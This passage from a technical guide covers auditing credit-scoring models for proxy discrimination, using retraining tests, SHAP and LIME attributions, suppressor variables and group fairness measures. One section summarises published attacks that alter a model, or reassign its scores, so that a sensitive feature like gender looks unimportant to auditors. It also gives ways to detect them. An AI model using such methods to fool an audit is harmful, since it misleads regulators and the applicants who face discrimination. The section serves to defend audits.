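The classifier used for this test should be at least as flexible as the lending model, or it could miss information that the lending model can use. But as Bingham and colleagues point out, a very flexible classifier may recover an attribute through an arbitrarily complex combination of inputs, which a simple scorecard might be unable to reproduce. If the lender uses a linear model, running both a linear and a flexible classifier shows how much of the information about the attribute the lending model could use.

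The tester can find out which features have taken over by running a fixed-model test on each remaining feature in both the original and the retrained model. In the loan example, permuting P leaves the original model's squared error unchanged but raises the retrained model's by 1.62. (This equals the remaining gap only by coincidence.) Permuting L raises the error by 2 in both models. Reliance on P has increased while reliance on L has not, so P is the substitute.

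Ranking the columns by their correlation with the removed feature takes less work but can miss important ones. Sharma simulated a feature for which about 91 percent of the people within a narrow range of values belonged to a group that made up 20 percent of the population. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and its AUC was 0.52. When Sharma ranked countries of origin in the Adult data by mutual information, another overall measure of association, "United States" came above China, India and Vietnam as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander race.

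After listing the likely substitutes, the tester removes them together with the suspected feature. Removing them one at a time would not work, because the retrained model can use a remaining near-duplicate in place of the removed one. For this reason, the leave-out measure in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* also covers sets of variables.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) instead divides the credit for shared information among the correlated features. For linear models with normally distributed features, its method matches an older formula that uses only the coefficients and correlations. In the loan example, that formula gives Z about 60 percent of the credit and P about 40 percent, although the original model gives P no weight. These shares fairly describe which columns carry the predictive signal, but they are misleading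 as a guide to which columns the model relies on.

**Removing features one after another.** A tester who enlarges the block of removed columns step by step, as Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest, should record the group gap as well as the loss. With the ten weak proxies described above, a linear learner gives these results after the removal of Z:

| Weak proxies left | Rise in squared error | Gap between group averages |
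|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first five removals together reduce the gap by 0.29, and the last one alone reduces it by 0.50. The columns are equally good proxies, but early removals have little effect because the remaining columns substitute for the removed ones. A tester who stopped after two or three removals would probably conclude, wrongly, that these columns had little to do with the gap.

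Ceccon and colleagues used sequential removal to study how proxies pass on bias in the recorded outcomes. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable outcomes to unfavorable in the training data but not in the test data. None of the models had the protected attribute as an input. They then measured the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly identified people with favorable outcomes.

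For gender in the Adult data, this difference rose from 0.08 with no outcomes changed to 0.21 with a fifth changed and 0.55 with all changed. For race in the Folktables data, where the proxies are much weaker, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The data sets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it varies the proxies within one data set. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly dropped the feature most correlated with the attribute, until a classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. As they removed the proxies, the changed outcomes had less effect on the difference between groups, especially in the Adult data. We would expect this if proxies take the place of the removed feature, since a model without gender can learn a bias against women only through columns that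 help reveal who is a woman.

### Reconstructing gender from credit data

A credit-scoring study shows how easily researchers can draw conclusions about a lending model from a reconstruction test. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) used 30,000 records of credit-card customers in Taiwan to predict default without using gender. They built twelve configurations by combining two kinds of model (logistic regression and XGBoost), three ways of correcting for the smaller number of defaults, and two sets of features. One set included age, education and marital status, and the other contained only financial features.

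The models were right 76 to 78 percent of the time. About a quarter of the customers defaulted, so always predicting no default would be right about 75 percent of the time on the unbalanced data. All twelve configurations scored close to ideal on three standard measures of group fairness. For example, the ratio between the groups' rates of favorable predictions reached 0.99, where 1 is ideal.

Navya and colleagues then trained separate models to predict gender from the other features. The best model had an AUC of 0.65. Age was the strongest predictor among the demographic features, and the credit limit and most recent bill were important among the financial ones. The researchers concluded that the lending models had learned to discriminate through these proxies, in a way that standard fairness measures could not detect.

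The evidence does not support that conclusion. The separate models show that the data contain some information about gender, but not that the lending models use it. The amount of information is also small, since an AUC of 0.65 is lower than any in the table from Ceccon and colleagues. If a normally distributed proxy in the loan example had that AUC, its correlation with Z would be about 0.26, and a linear model retrained without Z would keep a gap of only about 0.14 out of 2.

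Navya and colleagues also found that the attributions for age, education and marital status differed between men and women, and took this as a sign that the models used different logic for each group. But the average attribution for age will differ whenever men and women in the data differ in age, even if the model treats every 40-year-old identically. They also report no comparison with a model that was given gender, so their results cannot show whether any feature took gender's place.

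### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define more precisely what it would take to show that a model uses a proxy. They treat the model as a program and look for an intermediate computation inside it that meets two conditions:

- **Association:** its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute.
- **Influence:** changing its result, while keeping the other inputs the same, can change the model's output.

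They illustrate the definition with a bank whose applicants come from two predominantly white ZIP codes, w₁ and w₂, and two predominantly Black ones, b₁ and b₂. If the bank lends only in w₁ and w₂, the model contains a test for whether an applicant lives in a predominantly white ZIP code. The test reveals race and decides the outcome, so it meets both conditions. If the bank lends only in w₁ and b₁, perhaps because they are suburbs, ZIP code still affects the decision and the bank could still infer race from it. But whether an applicant lives in one of those two areas reveals nothing about race, so the model does not use a proxy.

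A third bank favors the white ZIP codes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. These extra offers remove the association between race and loan offers, so comparing approval rates would reveal no disparity. But the model still checks whether someone lives in a white ZIP code, and the result still affects its decisions. Near-ideal group measures, like those in the Taiwanese study, therefore don't rule out proxy use.

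In practice, few proxies are perfect, so Datta and colleagues set a threshold for each condition. The strength of association between an intermediate result X and the protected attribute A is

1 − (H(X | A) + H(A | X)) ÷ H(X, A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known, and H(X, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other perfectly and 0 if they are independent. X counts as a proxy if the association reaches a threshold ε. Influence is the probability that the model's decision changes when one person's value of X is replaced with another randomly chosen person's. It has to reach a second threshold, δ.

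The measure counts both how well a feature predicts the protected attribute and how well the attribute predicts the feature. Suppose that the four ZIP codes are equally common and each contains applicants of only one race. The test for w₁ or w₂ then has an association of 1 with race, and the test for w₁ or b₁ has an association of 0. The full ZIP code scores 0.5, because it reveals race exactly but race only narrows down the ZIP code. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way measure because, with enough features, the inputs as a whole will usually predict any protected attribute. Banning everything that predicts the attribute, without also requiring the attribute to predict it, would rule out most machine-learning models. A reconstruction test measures only how well the inputs predict the attribute, and it does not measure influence.

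In the loan example, P is strongly associated with Z but has no influence in the original model. It gains influence after retraining, so the model retrained with Z overwritten uses a proxy for the group marker instead of the marker itself.

Applying the definition requires access to the model's internal computations, not just its outputs. Datta and colleagues prove in a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), that no definition based only on a model's input-output behavior can have four properties that seem reasonable for proxy use. The search can also miss a proxy that consists of many separate computations, each with little influence. This is less of a problem in a linear model, because the search can consider the sum of any group of terms, including all ten weak proxies in the earlier example.

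### When to stop removing

A tester who keeps removing columns until nothing predicts group membership will usually remove legitimate information too. Suppose that the repayment measure L in the loan example has a correlation of 0.3 with Z, while everything else stays the same. The original model is still Z + L, but its gap is now 2.6, of which L accounts for 0.6. Removing columns in turn and retraining a linear model gives:

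| Columns available | Rise in squared error | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Z, P and L | 0 | 2.60 |
| P and L | 0.19 | 2.23 |
| L only | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| None | 2.60 | 0 |

Removing L as well would close the gap, but the model would then give everyone the same score.

A legitimate feature such as L can also become a partial proxy during retraining. When Z and P are removed, the coefficient of L rises from 1 to 1.3, because past repayment is then the best remaining predictor of the group. A gap of 0.78 remains, of which 0.60 reflects the groups' different repayment records at the original coefficient and 0.18 comes from using L as a stand-in for Z. To separate the two parts, a tester can take the model trained with Z and give every applicant the same value of Z. The coefficient of L then stays at 1, and the gap is 0.60.

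People have to judge whether a gap of 0.60 is acceptable, because statistics can't settle it. Datta and colleagues leave this to a "normative judgment oracle", their term for people who decide whether each case of proxy use is appropriate. These judges might accept a case because of business necessity, for instance. The method finds the cases, and a model counts as discriminating by proxy only if the judges reject at least one.

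Lenders already make such judgments. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors involved in American fair-lending work for *The Fair Lending Model*. Reviewers typically begin by asking whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. A regulator described lists of green, yellow and red variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones may not enter a model. Such a column-by-column review would probably miss the ten weak proxies, because none is alarming on its own.

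The legal minimum is unsettled. The CFPB rule that removed the effects test took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). But Black and colleagues point out that the rule leaves open whether the underlying statute prohibits neutral practices with unequal effects, and that courts have consistently found that it does. A lender therefore takes a legal risk if it stops removing proxies once it has ruled out intentional discrimination.

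Sharma suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as a benchmark. A lender could measure how strongly the most revealing range of credit scores indicates group membership, and investigate any feature that indicates it more strongly. This makes decisions about features more consistent, but it also carries over any mistake in the original decision to accept credit scores.

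A lender may also be able to alter a proxy instead of removing it. In Californian census data, Sharma found that about 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12 percent of people overall. Removing education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead adjusted each person's education level, using a correction calculated from their other features, so that lacking a diploma would reveal less about race. At three settings of one version of this method, the altered column preserved between 51 and 89 percent of the AUC that removing education lost.

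The correction makes the column less revealing on its own, which is all Sharma's method aims to do, but it does not prevent substitution. The income model receives both the altered column and the features used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough learner could subtract the correction and recover the original education level. A lender that alters a proxy this way should repeat the reconstruction test on all the columns together and check the gap again after retraining.

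## Reading the changed attributions

When a tester overwrites Z in the loan example and retrains, the substitution also appears in the attributions. Z loses its attribution, and P, which had none, gains one. This change is worth interpreting only if the attributions before and after retraining measure the same thing.

### Making the two sets comparable

An attribution compares an applicant with reference data, so it depends on who is in those data. The original model gives Z a coefficient of 1. For an applicant with Z = 1, the attribution to Z is 1 if the reference data contain all applicants, whose mean Z is 0. It falls to 0.4 if the data contain only approved applicants, 80 percent of whom have Z = 1, because their mean Z is 0.6. A tester should therefore explain the same applicants with both models and use the same reference rows, changing only the overwritten column.

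Both sets of attributions also need to be on the same output scale. Many classifiers compute log odds and then convert them to a probability. A contribution of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

Retraining can change a feature's attribution on the log-odds scale without changing it on the probability scale. Suppose that the log odds of repayment are 2Z + L, that Z and L are independent, and that the data contain no proxy for Z. Averaged over both groups, an applicant with L = 1 has a repayment probability of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for one with L = 0. A good model retrained without Z predicts these probabilities, so the average attribution for L stays at 0.11 on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, L's attribution falls from 1 to 0.45, the log odds for a probability of 0.61, although L is as useful as before.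 A tester who looked only at log odds might wrongly conclude that the retrained model relied less on repayment history.

The attribution method and its settings should stay the same too. The tester can check the software on a linear model, whose exact SHAP values are known. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this check on the log-odds scale and found errors below 0.000005. To summarize a feature over many applicants, the tester should average the absolute attributions, because a feature's signed attributions in a linear model average exactly zero over the reference data, however much the model relies on that feature.

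Balfaqih and Arief also measured how much attributions vary between training runs. They trained six models 20 times each to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air, using 5,964 records and 47 features, and computed SHAP values for every run. For each pair of a model's runs, they divided the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for a baseline neural network. Two lists with three features in common have an overlap of 0.43, so two runs of that network typically agreed on fewer than three of their top five. Each run also used a new split of the data, so these figures include sampling variation.

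The top-five lists also differed between kinds of model, with an average overlap of 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. A tester who retrains with a different kind of model may therefore see large changes in the attributions that are unrelated to the suspected feature.

Correlated features make this instability worse. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable importance rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. They prove that when features are correlated and interchangeable, a ranking cannot always be faithful to each model, stable across retrainings and complete (placing every feature in order). In gradient boosting, for example, the first tree has to choose one of the interchangeable columns, and that column captures most of the signal they share. The random seed determines which column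 is chosen. In their idealized model, the chosen column gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is the correlation, so the ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of two such columns as a coin flip and conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable. The ranking is a coin flip only if the columns are interchangeable, and Z and P are not, because Z predicts the outcome better. The ten weak proxies from the previous section are interchangeable, so any of them could rank first in a boosted model retrained without Z.

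Their remedy is to average the attributions of about 25 models and report ties. This describes well what the training procedure tends to produce, but the lender is asking about one existing model, whose attributions may correctly differ from the average.

### One applicant before and after

Consider an applicant with Z = 1, P = 1.2 and L = −0.5. All three features have a mean of zero, so each attribution is the coefficient times the value:

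| Model | Z column | P | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Z + L | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained: 0.9P + L | 0 | 1.08 | −0.5 | 0.58 |

The zero for the overwritten column only confirms that the overwriting worked, since a well-trained model should not depend on random values. The result would be the same if the lender's original model had been 0.9P + L, which doesn't use Z, so the zero is not evidence for or against bias.

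The rise in P's attribution from 0 to 1.08 shows that the retrained model uses P, but not that the original did, because P gained its weight only in retraining. To find out whether the original used P, the tester should look at P's attributions in the original model for many applicants, or change P and query that model again. Here, those attributions are all zero, and changing P doesn't change the original model's output.

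A rise somewhere is often a matter of arithmetic. SHAP values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. If the overwritten column's attribution falls to zero, then

total change in the other attributions = the column's former attribution + change in (score − average score)

For this applicant, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, all of which goes to P. Even if the score had not changed, the other attributions would have had to rise by 1 in total. The same would happen if the lender removed one of two identical income columns, so a rise in another feature's attribution is not in itself a sign of bias.

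The scores can change instead. If the tester removes P as well, the retrained model is L. The applicant's score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and no other feature's attribution changes. A single score can move in either direction, but across all applicants the scores move closer to the average. Their variance is 2 in the original model, 1.81 after retraining without Z, and 1 after retraining without Z and P. A tester should therefore report the spread of the scores alongside the attributions. If the spread has barely changed, redistribution was unavoidable, and the useful information is which features gained attribution.

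This arithmetic does not apply to LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the score. With LIME, the coefficient of P would rise from 0 to about 0.9.

### When every attribution is small

Another applicant might have P = 0.1 and L = 0.05. The retrained model attributes 0.09 to P and 0.05 to L, so neither attribution stands out. As with the SUBPLEX cluster, this does not show that the model's decisions are inconsistent.

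A tester can check a whole cluster of such applicants by first looking at the spread of their scores. If the scores vary widely, the model distinguishes between these applicants, and many small attributions are probably adding up. If all the scores are close to the average, the model may simply be treating these applicants as average.

The tester can check whether the distinctions are useful by measuring the model's accuracy within the cluster on applicants outside the training data. If the model is more accurate than a rule that always predicts the cluster's more common outcome, it has learned a real pattern.

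The most direct check for arbitrariness is to train with several seeds and compare each applicant's scores across runs. If scores within the cluster are strongly correlated between runs, the decisions follow a repeatable rule, but if they are uncorrelated, the seed largely determines how those applicants rank.

Comparing approvals alone can mislead, because many applicants in such a cluster may be near the cutoff. Suppose each applicant's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Someone who averages 0.14 above the cutoff is almost always approved, while someone who averages 0.02 above it is rejected in about a third of runs. The second applicant's decision depends on chance because their average score is close to the cutoff, not because the model lacks a rule.

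### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The calculations so far use marginal Shapley values, which ignore correlations between features. Using conditional values, which account for them, changes what the comparison appears to show about P.

For the original model, L is independent of the other features and keeps its attribution of −0.5 under both versions. The conditional calculation for Z and P needs the expected score, leaving L aside, for each set of known features:

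- With neither known, it is 0.
- With only Z known, it is 1.
- With only P known, it is the expected value of Z given P = 1.2. If the noise in P is normally distributed, this is almost exactly 1, because such a high P nearly always means Z = 1.
- With both known, it is 1.

P raises the expected score by 1 if it becomes known before Z, and by nothing if it becomes known after. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so P gets 0.5, and by the same reasoning Z gets 0.5. P receives half the credit although the original model gives it a coefficient of zero.

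| Model and version | Z | P | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, marginal | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Original, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Retrained, marginal | 0 | 1.08 | −0.5 |
| Retrained, conditional, with the overwritten column | 0 | 1.08 | −0.5 |
| Retrained, conditional, with the real Z | 0.405 | 0.675 | −0.5 |

With marginal values, P's attribution goes from 0 to 1.08, which correctly shows that only the retrained model uses P. With conditional values, it goes from 0.5 to 1.08, and a tester could easily conclude that the original model already used P and the retrained model uses it more.

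The last row of the table comes from explaining the retrained model with the real Z among the features, although the model never saw it. Z's attribution falls only from 0.5 to 0.405, because Z helps to predict P. This is misleading about how much the model relies on Z, but it does show that the scores still reflect group membership.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed the same effect with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had marginal attributions of zero, but its conditional attributions were not zero because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using conditional attributions to detect a model's implicit dependence on an excluded sensitive feature, but note that simpler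 checks, such as correlation analysis, can also find substitutes for that feature.

They argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the question. In a test on LendingClub loans, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their means, one at a time, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal values. This result is partly built into the test, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the amount that setting the feature to its mean removes from the output. Conditional values did better in a biological example, where the aim was to find the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. In that example, the researchers cared about which genes carried the signal, not which ones a particular model used.

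Marginal values are the better choice for the lender's question about its existing model. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that they depend only on variables that appear in the model. Their weakness, which permutation tests share, is that they run the model on unrealistic combinations of features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contrasts this with the drawback of conditional values, which require the tester to model how the features are related.

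Errors in that extra model affect the attributions. The method that Chen and colleagues use for linear models assumes that the features are jointly normal. This assumption fails in the loan example because Z takes only two values, so the method would attribute 0.54 to P and 0.46 to Z instead of 0.5 to each.

The names can also be confusing, because some papers call conditional values "observational" and marginal ones "interventional". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the intervention is on the numbers entering the model, not on the real-world facts they represent. A tester should check which version the software computes and use that version for both models.

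### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve predictions without being associated with the outcome. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. The simplest example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) has two features. One equals the outcome plus a disturbance, and the other is the disturbance alone. The second predicts nothing by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the outcome exactly. The 12 signal-free features in the earlier remove-and-retrain example played the same role.

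In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. In the example's formula, diabetes raises the reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. A reading of 125, 40 above the baseline, suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but eating 100 units would fully explain the increase. Attributions therefore show higher carbohydrate intake lowering the predicted risk, although one breakfast doesn't affect whether someone has diabetes.

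Suppressors matter for bias testing because a protected attribute can be one. Suppose that a lender cannot observe L and has only a credit-bureau measure, M = L + 0.5Z, which favors one group because the bureau's records are less complete for the other. Suppose also that repayment depends only on L, so it is unrelated to Z. The best model is then M − 0.5Z, which equals L. This model relies on Z, and every applicant gets an attribution of −0.5 or 0.5 for it. Permuting Z raises the squared error by 0.5, even though the two groups have the same average score under the model.

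If a tester overwrites Z and retrains, the best linear model is 0.8M. The squared error rises by 0.2, and a gap of 0.8 opens between the groups. Two applicants who both have L = −0.5 show what happens:

| Applicant | M | Original score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, L = −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Z = −1, L = −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The original model treated them alike by correcting the bureau's error, which the retrained model does not correct. An American lender could not lawfully make this correction if Z were race or sex, but a tester still needs to recognize when a model is making it. The large attribution on Z correctly showed that the original model relied on Z, but it was poor evidence that the model disadvantaged either group.

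Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question whether a model in this position "uses" the attribute at all. They argue that for attributions to help people diagnose models, a feature should get a non-zero attribution only if it is associated with the outcome. LIME, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP can fail this standard. But it is a poor test of reliance as this reference defines it, because changing Z while holding M fixed changes the score. The criticism applies to what people infer from the attribution, such as that Z itself predicts repayment.

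A tester can look for a suppressor by checking whether the suspected feature is associated with the outcome on its own, and whether the original scores differ between its values. In the example, neither is true. But checking features one at a time misses interactions, as Martin and Haufe also stress. If two independent features each equal +1 or −1 at random, neither alone helps predict their product, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that gives the breakfast no credit, but it requires knowing what causes what in the data.

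### Biases of the attribution methods

An attribution can also reflect the method more than the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with a design much like a retraining test. They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In one, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so the watermark was uncorrelated with the animal. In the third, no training image had a watermark.

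The networks learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on images similar to their training images, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Those trained with the uninformative watermark had an AUC of 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

Five attribution methods gave nearly the same results under all three conditions. The watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution when a test image had the watermark, and about the average when it did not. The watermark's presence in the test image explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in these figures, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. A tester who relied on these attributions would have missed most of what retraining had changed, although the accuracy figures showed it.

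Part of the explanation seems to be how the images were coded. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that dark pixels had high values, two of the methods gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Some methods effectively multiply a pixel's value by its weight, so the result depends on which shade is coded as zero. A pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1 gets an attribution of 0.9. Reversing the coding changes the value to 0.1, the weight to −1 and the attribution to −0.1, although the model makes the same predictions. The SHAP formula for linear models avoids this by subtracting the mean from the value before multiplying by the weight. If the mean is 0.5, the attribution is 0.4 under both codings. A lender should still be wary of any method that measures features from an arbitrary zero.

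Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured the biases of six attribution methods on data with no pattern to learn. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 8,000 random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, using ten seeds for each model. They then recorded which item each method ranked as most important in 1,000 other sequences. The models performed at about chance level, so the methods should not have favored any position in the sequence.

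The methods nevertheless had systematic preferences. Kamp and colleagues scored position bias from 0, for no preference, to 1. For ModernBERT on sequences of periods and commas, the score was 0.66 for the simplest gradient method, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. ModernBERT tended to produce less position bias than BERT but more bias toward particular words or punctuation marks. The method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest bias too, so an explanation that differs from the others deserves extra suspicion.

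If the attributions have the same bias before and after retraining, subtracting one set from the other cancels it. These results suggest that the bias may not cancel completely, because the preferences varied between models and seeds. The results come from text, and the size of the preferences in credit data is unknown. A lender could measure it by training several models on shuffled outcomes and computing their attributions. Any pattern that also appears in those attributions is not evidence of a rule for judging applicants.

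### Attributions altered to hide a feature

All of these problems can arise when everyone is honest, but someone who wants a model to pass an audit can also alter it so that the suspected feature appears unimportant. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) did this with neural networks on four data sets (Adult, German credit, a bank marketing set and COMPAS). They targeted ten combinations of data set and sensitive feature, such as gender, age or race, and checked the results with six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME.

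In the Adult data, gender's average position in the SHAP ranking fell from about 4.5 to 12, where higher numbers mean less importance. SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the training data before the change, and for almost none afterwards. The other methods showed similar falls, and the effect also appeared in unseen cases.

The alteration lowered test accuracy by two to three percentage points on three of the data sets and by four to six on the small German one. It also changed between 7 and 19 percent of test predictions. Measured fairness rose for some models and fell for others.

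A retraining test showed that the altered models were still getting information from the sensitive feature, which their attributions had not revealed. Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison models with the feature held constant, and these were less accurate than the altered models. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier section on accuracy, and it works here because it relies on a loss of performance rather than on attributions. Another direct check would be to switch the feature's value and query the altered model again.

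*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a newer attack that leaves the model unchanged and reassigns its output scores among people. Khan and Khan tested it on 520 patient records from Bangladesh and the 1,000 applicants in the German credit data, with gender as the protected feature. For a logistic regression on the patient data, SHAP attributions for gender were effectively zero after the attack.

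The effect on fairness measures was less consistent than Khan and Khan suggest. In the patient data, the difference between the groups' rates of favorable predictions was 0.47 before the attack. One setting brought it to −0.01 but worsened another measure, equal odds, from 0.03 to −0.26. In the German data, the difference started at −0.06, and five of the six settings moved it further from zero. These results come from only about 100 patients and 200 applicants, the fifth of each data set held out for testing.

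Even so, the attack shows that an auditor who receives a file of scores cannot assume they are the model's own output. The auditor could detect substituted scores by independently running the model on a sample of the same records, one at a time, and comparing the results with the file.

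## Reading the changes in subpopulations

A lender also needs to know how retraining changes the treatment of particular groups of applicants. To measure this, a tester must compare the same people under both models and allow for changes in a group's results that are unrelated to the suspected feature.

### Following the same applicants through both models

A subpopulation defined by an attribute, such as all applicants under 25, contains the same people whichever model scores them. This isn't true of an attribution cluster, because the clustering program builds it from one model's attributions. Retraining changes the attributions, so the program draws new boundaries.

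Cluster numbers and colors can't be compared across runs. K-means usually starts from random positions and numbers the clusters arbitrarily, so the original model's cluster 1 and the retrained model's cluster 1 may have no applicants in common. To track how applicants move between clusters, the tester clusters the same test rows under both models and counts the applicants in each pairing of an original cluster with a retrained one.

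Suppose that the loan example has 1,000 applicants, with L and the noise in P normally distributed, and that the tester asks for two clusters each time. In the original model, k-means separates the groups, because the attribution for Z is always 1 or −1. In the retrained model, the best split is between applicants with positive and negative values of P. The cross-tabulation might then be:

| | Retrained model, cluster 1 | Retrained model, cluster 2 |
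|---|---|---|
| Original model, cluster 1 (Z = 1) | 10 | 490 |
| Original model, cluster 2 (Z = −1) | 490 | 10 |

Only 20 applicants have changed groups, but the program has swapped the clusters' numbers. A tester who matched clusters by number would think that 980 applicants had changed groups.

The retrained model's attributions have a second natural split, between high and low values of L. This split explains 35 percent of the variation in the attributions and the split on P explains 37 percent, so k-means can produce either one. If it splits on L, each cell of the table contains about 250 people and the old clusters seem to have disappeared, even though the retrained model is the same one that can produce the split on P. The tester should therefore run k-means from many starting points and make the same table for two models that differ only in their random seed. If changing the seed makes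 as many people switch clusters as removing the feature does, the switching is not evidence about the feature. In the SUBPLEX study, these tables could have shown where the members of the original five clusters went.

Attribution clusters are also a poor basis for judging how a model treats people. For example, a cluster with strongly negative SHAP attributions has low scores by construction. Clusters are better for finding people to examine, and the tester can then count how many members of each cluster belong to each demographic group.

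### What to measure for each group

For each group, the tester should record these measures under both models:

- **Average score.**
- **Selection rate:** the share of the group that the model approves.
- **Error rates:** for example, the share of the group's good applicants whom the model rejects.
- **Calibration:** whether the group's outcomes match its predictions, on average and at each level of the score.
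- **Sample size:** the number of people in the group and the number of defaults among them.

These measures can move in different directions. Suppose that the lender in the loan example approves every applicant with a score above 0 and regards any outcome above 0 as a good loan. The noise in the outcome is also normal, with a variance of 1. Both models then approve half of all applicants, but they treat the groups differently:

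| | Original, Z = 1 | Original, Z = −1 | Retrained, Z = 1 | Retrained, Z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Selection rate | 84% | 16% | 77% | 23% |
| Good applicants rejected | 7% | 55% | 13% | 46% |
| Average outcome minus average score | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |

Retraining without Z brings the two groups' selection rates and error rates closer together, but it makes calibration worse. The retrained model underestimates outcomes for the group with better outcomes (Z = 1) and overestimates them for the other group. Among applicants with the same score from the retrained model, those with Z = 1 have outcomes about 0.60 higher on average. A tester could therefore report an improvement or a decline, depending on whether they measured only selection rates or only calibration.

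Real lenders also have trouble measuring error rates. They learn who repays only among the people they approve, so they cannot directly count the good applicants they rejected.

### Scoring each feature by its effect on bias

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, turn the before-and-after comparison into a score for each feature:

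score of feature j = bias of the retrained model − bias of the original model

Before retraining, the tester either shuffles column j (the permutation version) or deletes it (the occlusion version). The bias can be any measure of unequal treatment, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates. The score is negative if removing the feature reduced the bias and positive if removing it made the bias worse.

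Little and colleagues tested the scores on simulated data with 1,000 cases and ten features. About a fifth of the cases belonged to a protected group, and the first two features averaged one standard deviation higher in that group. The first five features all affected the outcome with similar strength, and the other five had almost no effect. Using random forests, they found strongly negative scores for the first two features with both versions, as they expected.

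The simulation is an easy test because the first two features have a correlation of only about 0.14, so they can hardly replace each other. With a linear learner, the gap between the groups' average predictions would start at about 10, with each of the two features contributing 5. Removing one would reduce the gap to about 5.7, so the score of −4.3 would be close to the feature's real contribution.

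Little and colleagues acknowledge that the permutation score may miss a feature's contribution when other features are correlated with both it and the protected attribute. In the loan example, removing Z alone gives a score of −0.38 and removing P alone gives 0, but removing both gives −2, which is the whole gap. Little and colleagues suggest permuting correlated features together, which requires the tester to know or infer which features are correlated.

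Retraining once per feature is slow when there are many features. For the occlusion score, Little and colleagues use a shortcut called minipatch learning. They train 2,000 small models, each on a random 20 percent of the rows and 20 percent of the features, and measure each model's bias on the rows it was not trained on. A feature's score is the average bias of the models trained without it minus the average bias of all the models, so scoring another feature requires no further training.

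With the shortcut, any given feature is missing from about 80 percent of the small models, and these models count in both averages. The score is therefore only about a fifth of the difference between models without the feature and models with it. Any particular substitute is missing about as often, so the shortcut is better at detecting a feature that has close substitutes, but it makes the test less like the lender's model, which has all the columns at once.

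Using this shortcut with gender as the protected attribute, Little and colleagues examined two public data sets:

| | Adult (income) | German (credit) |
|---|---|---|
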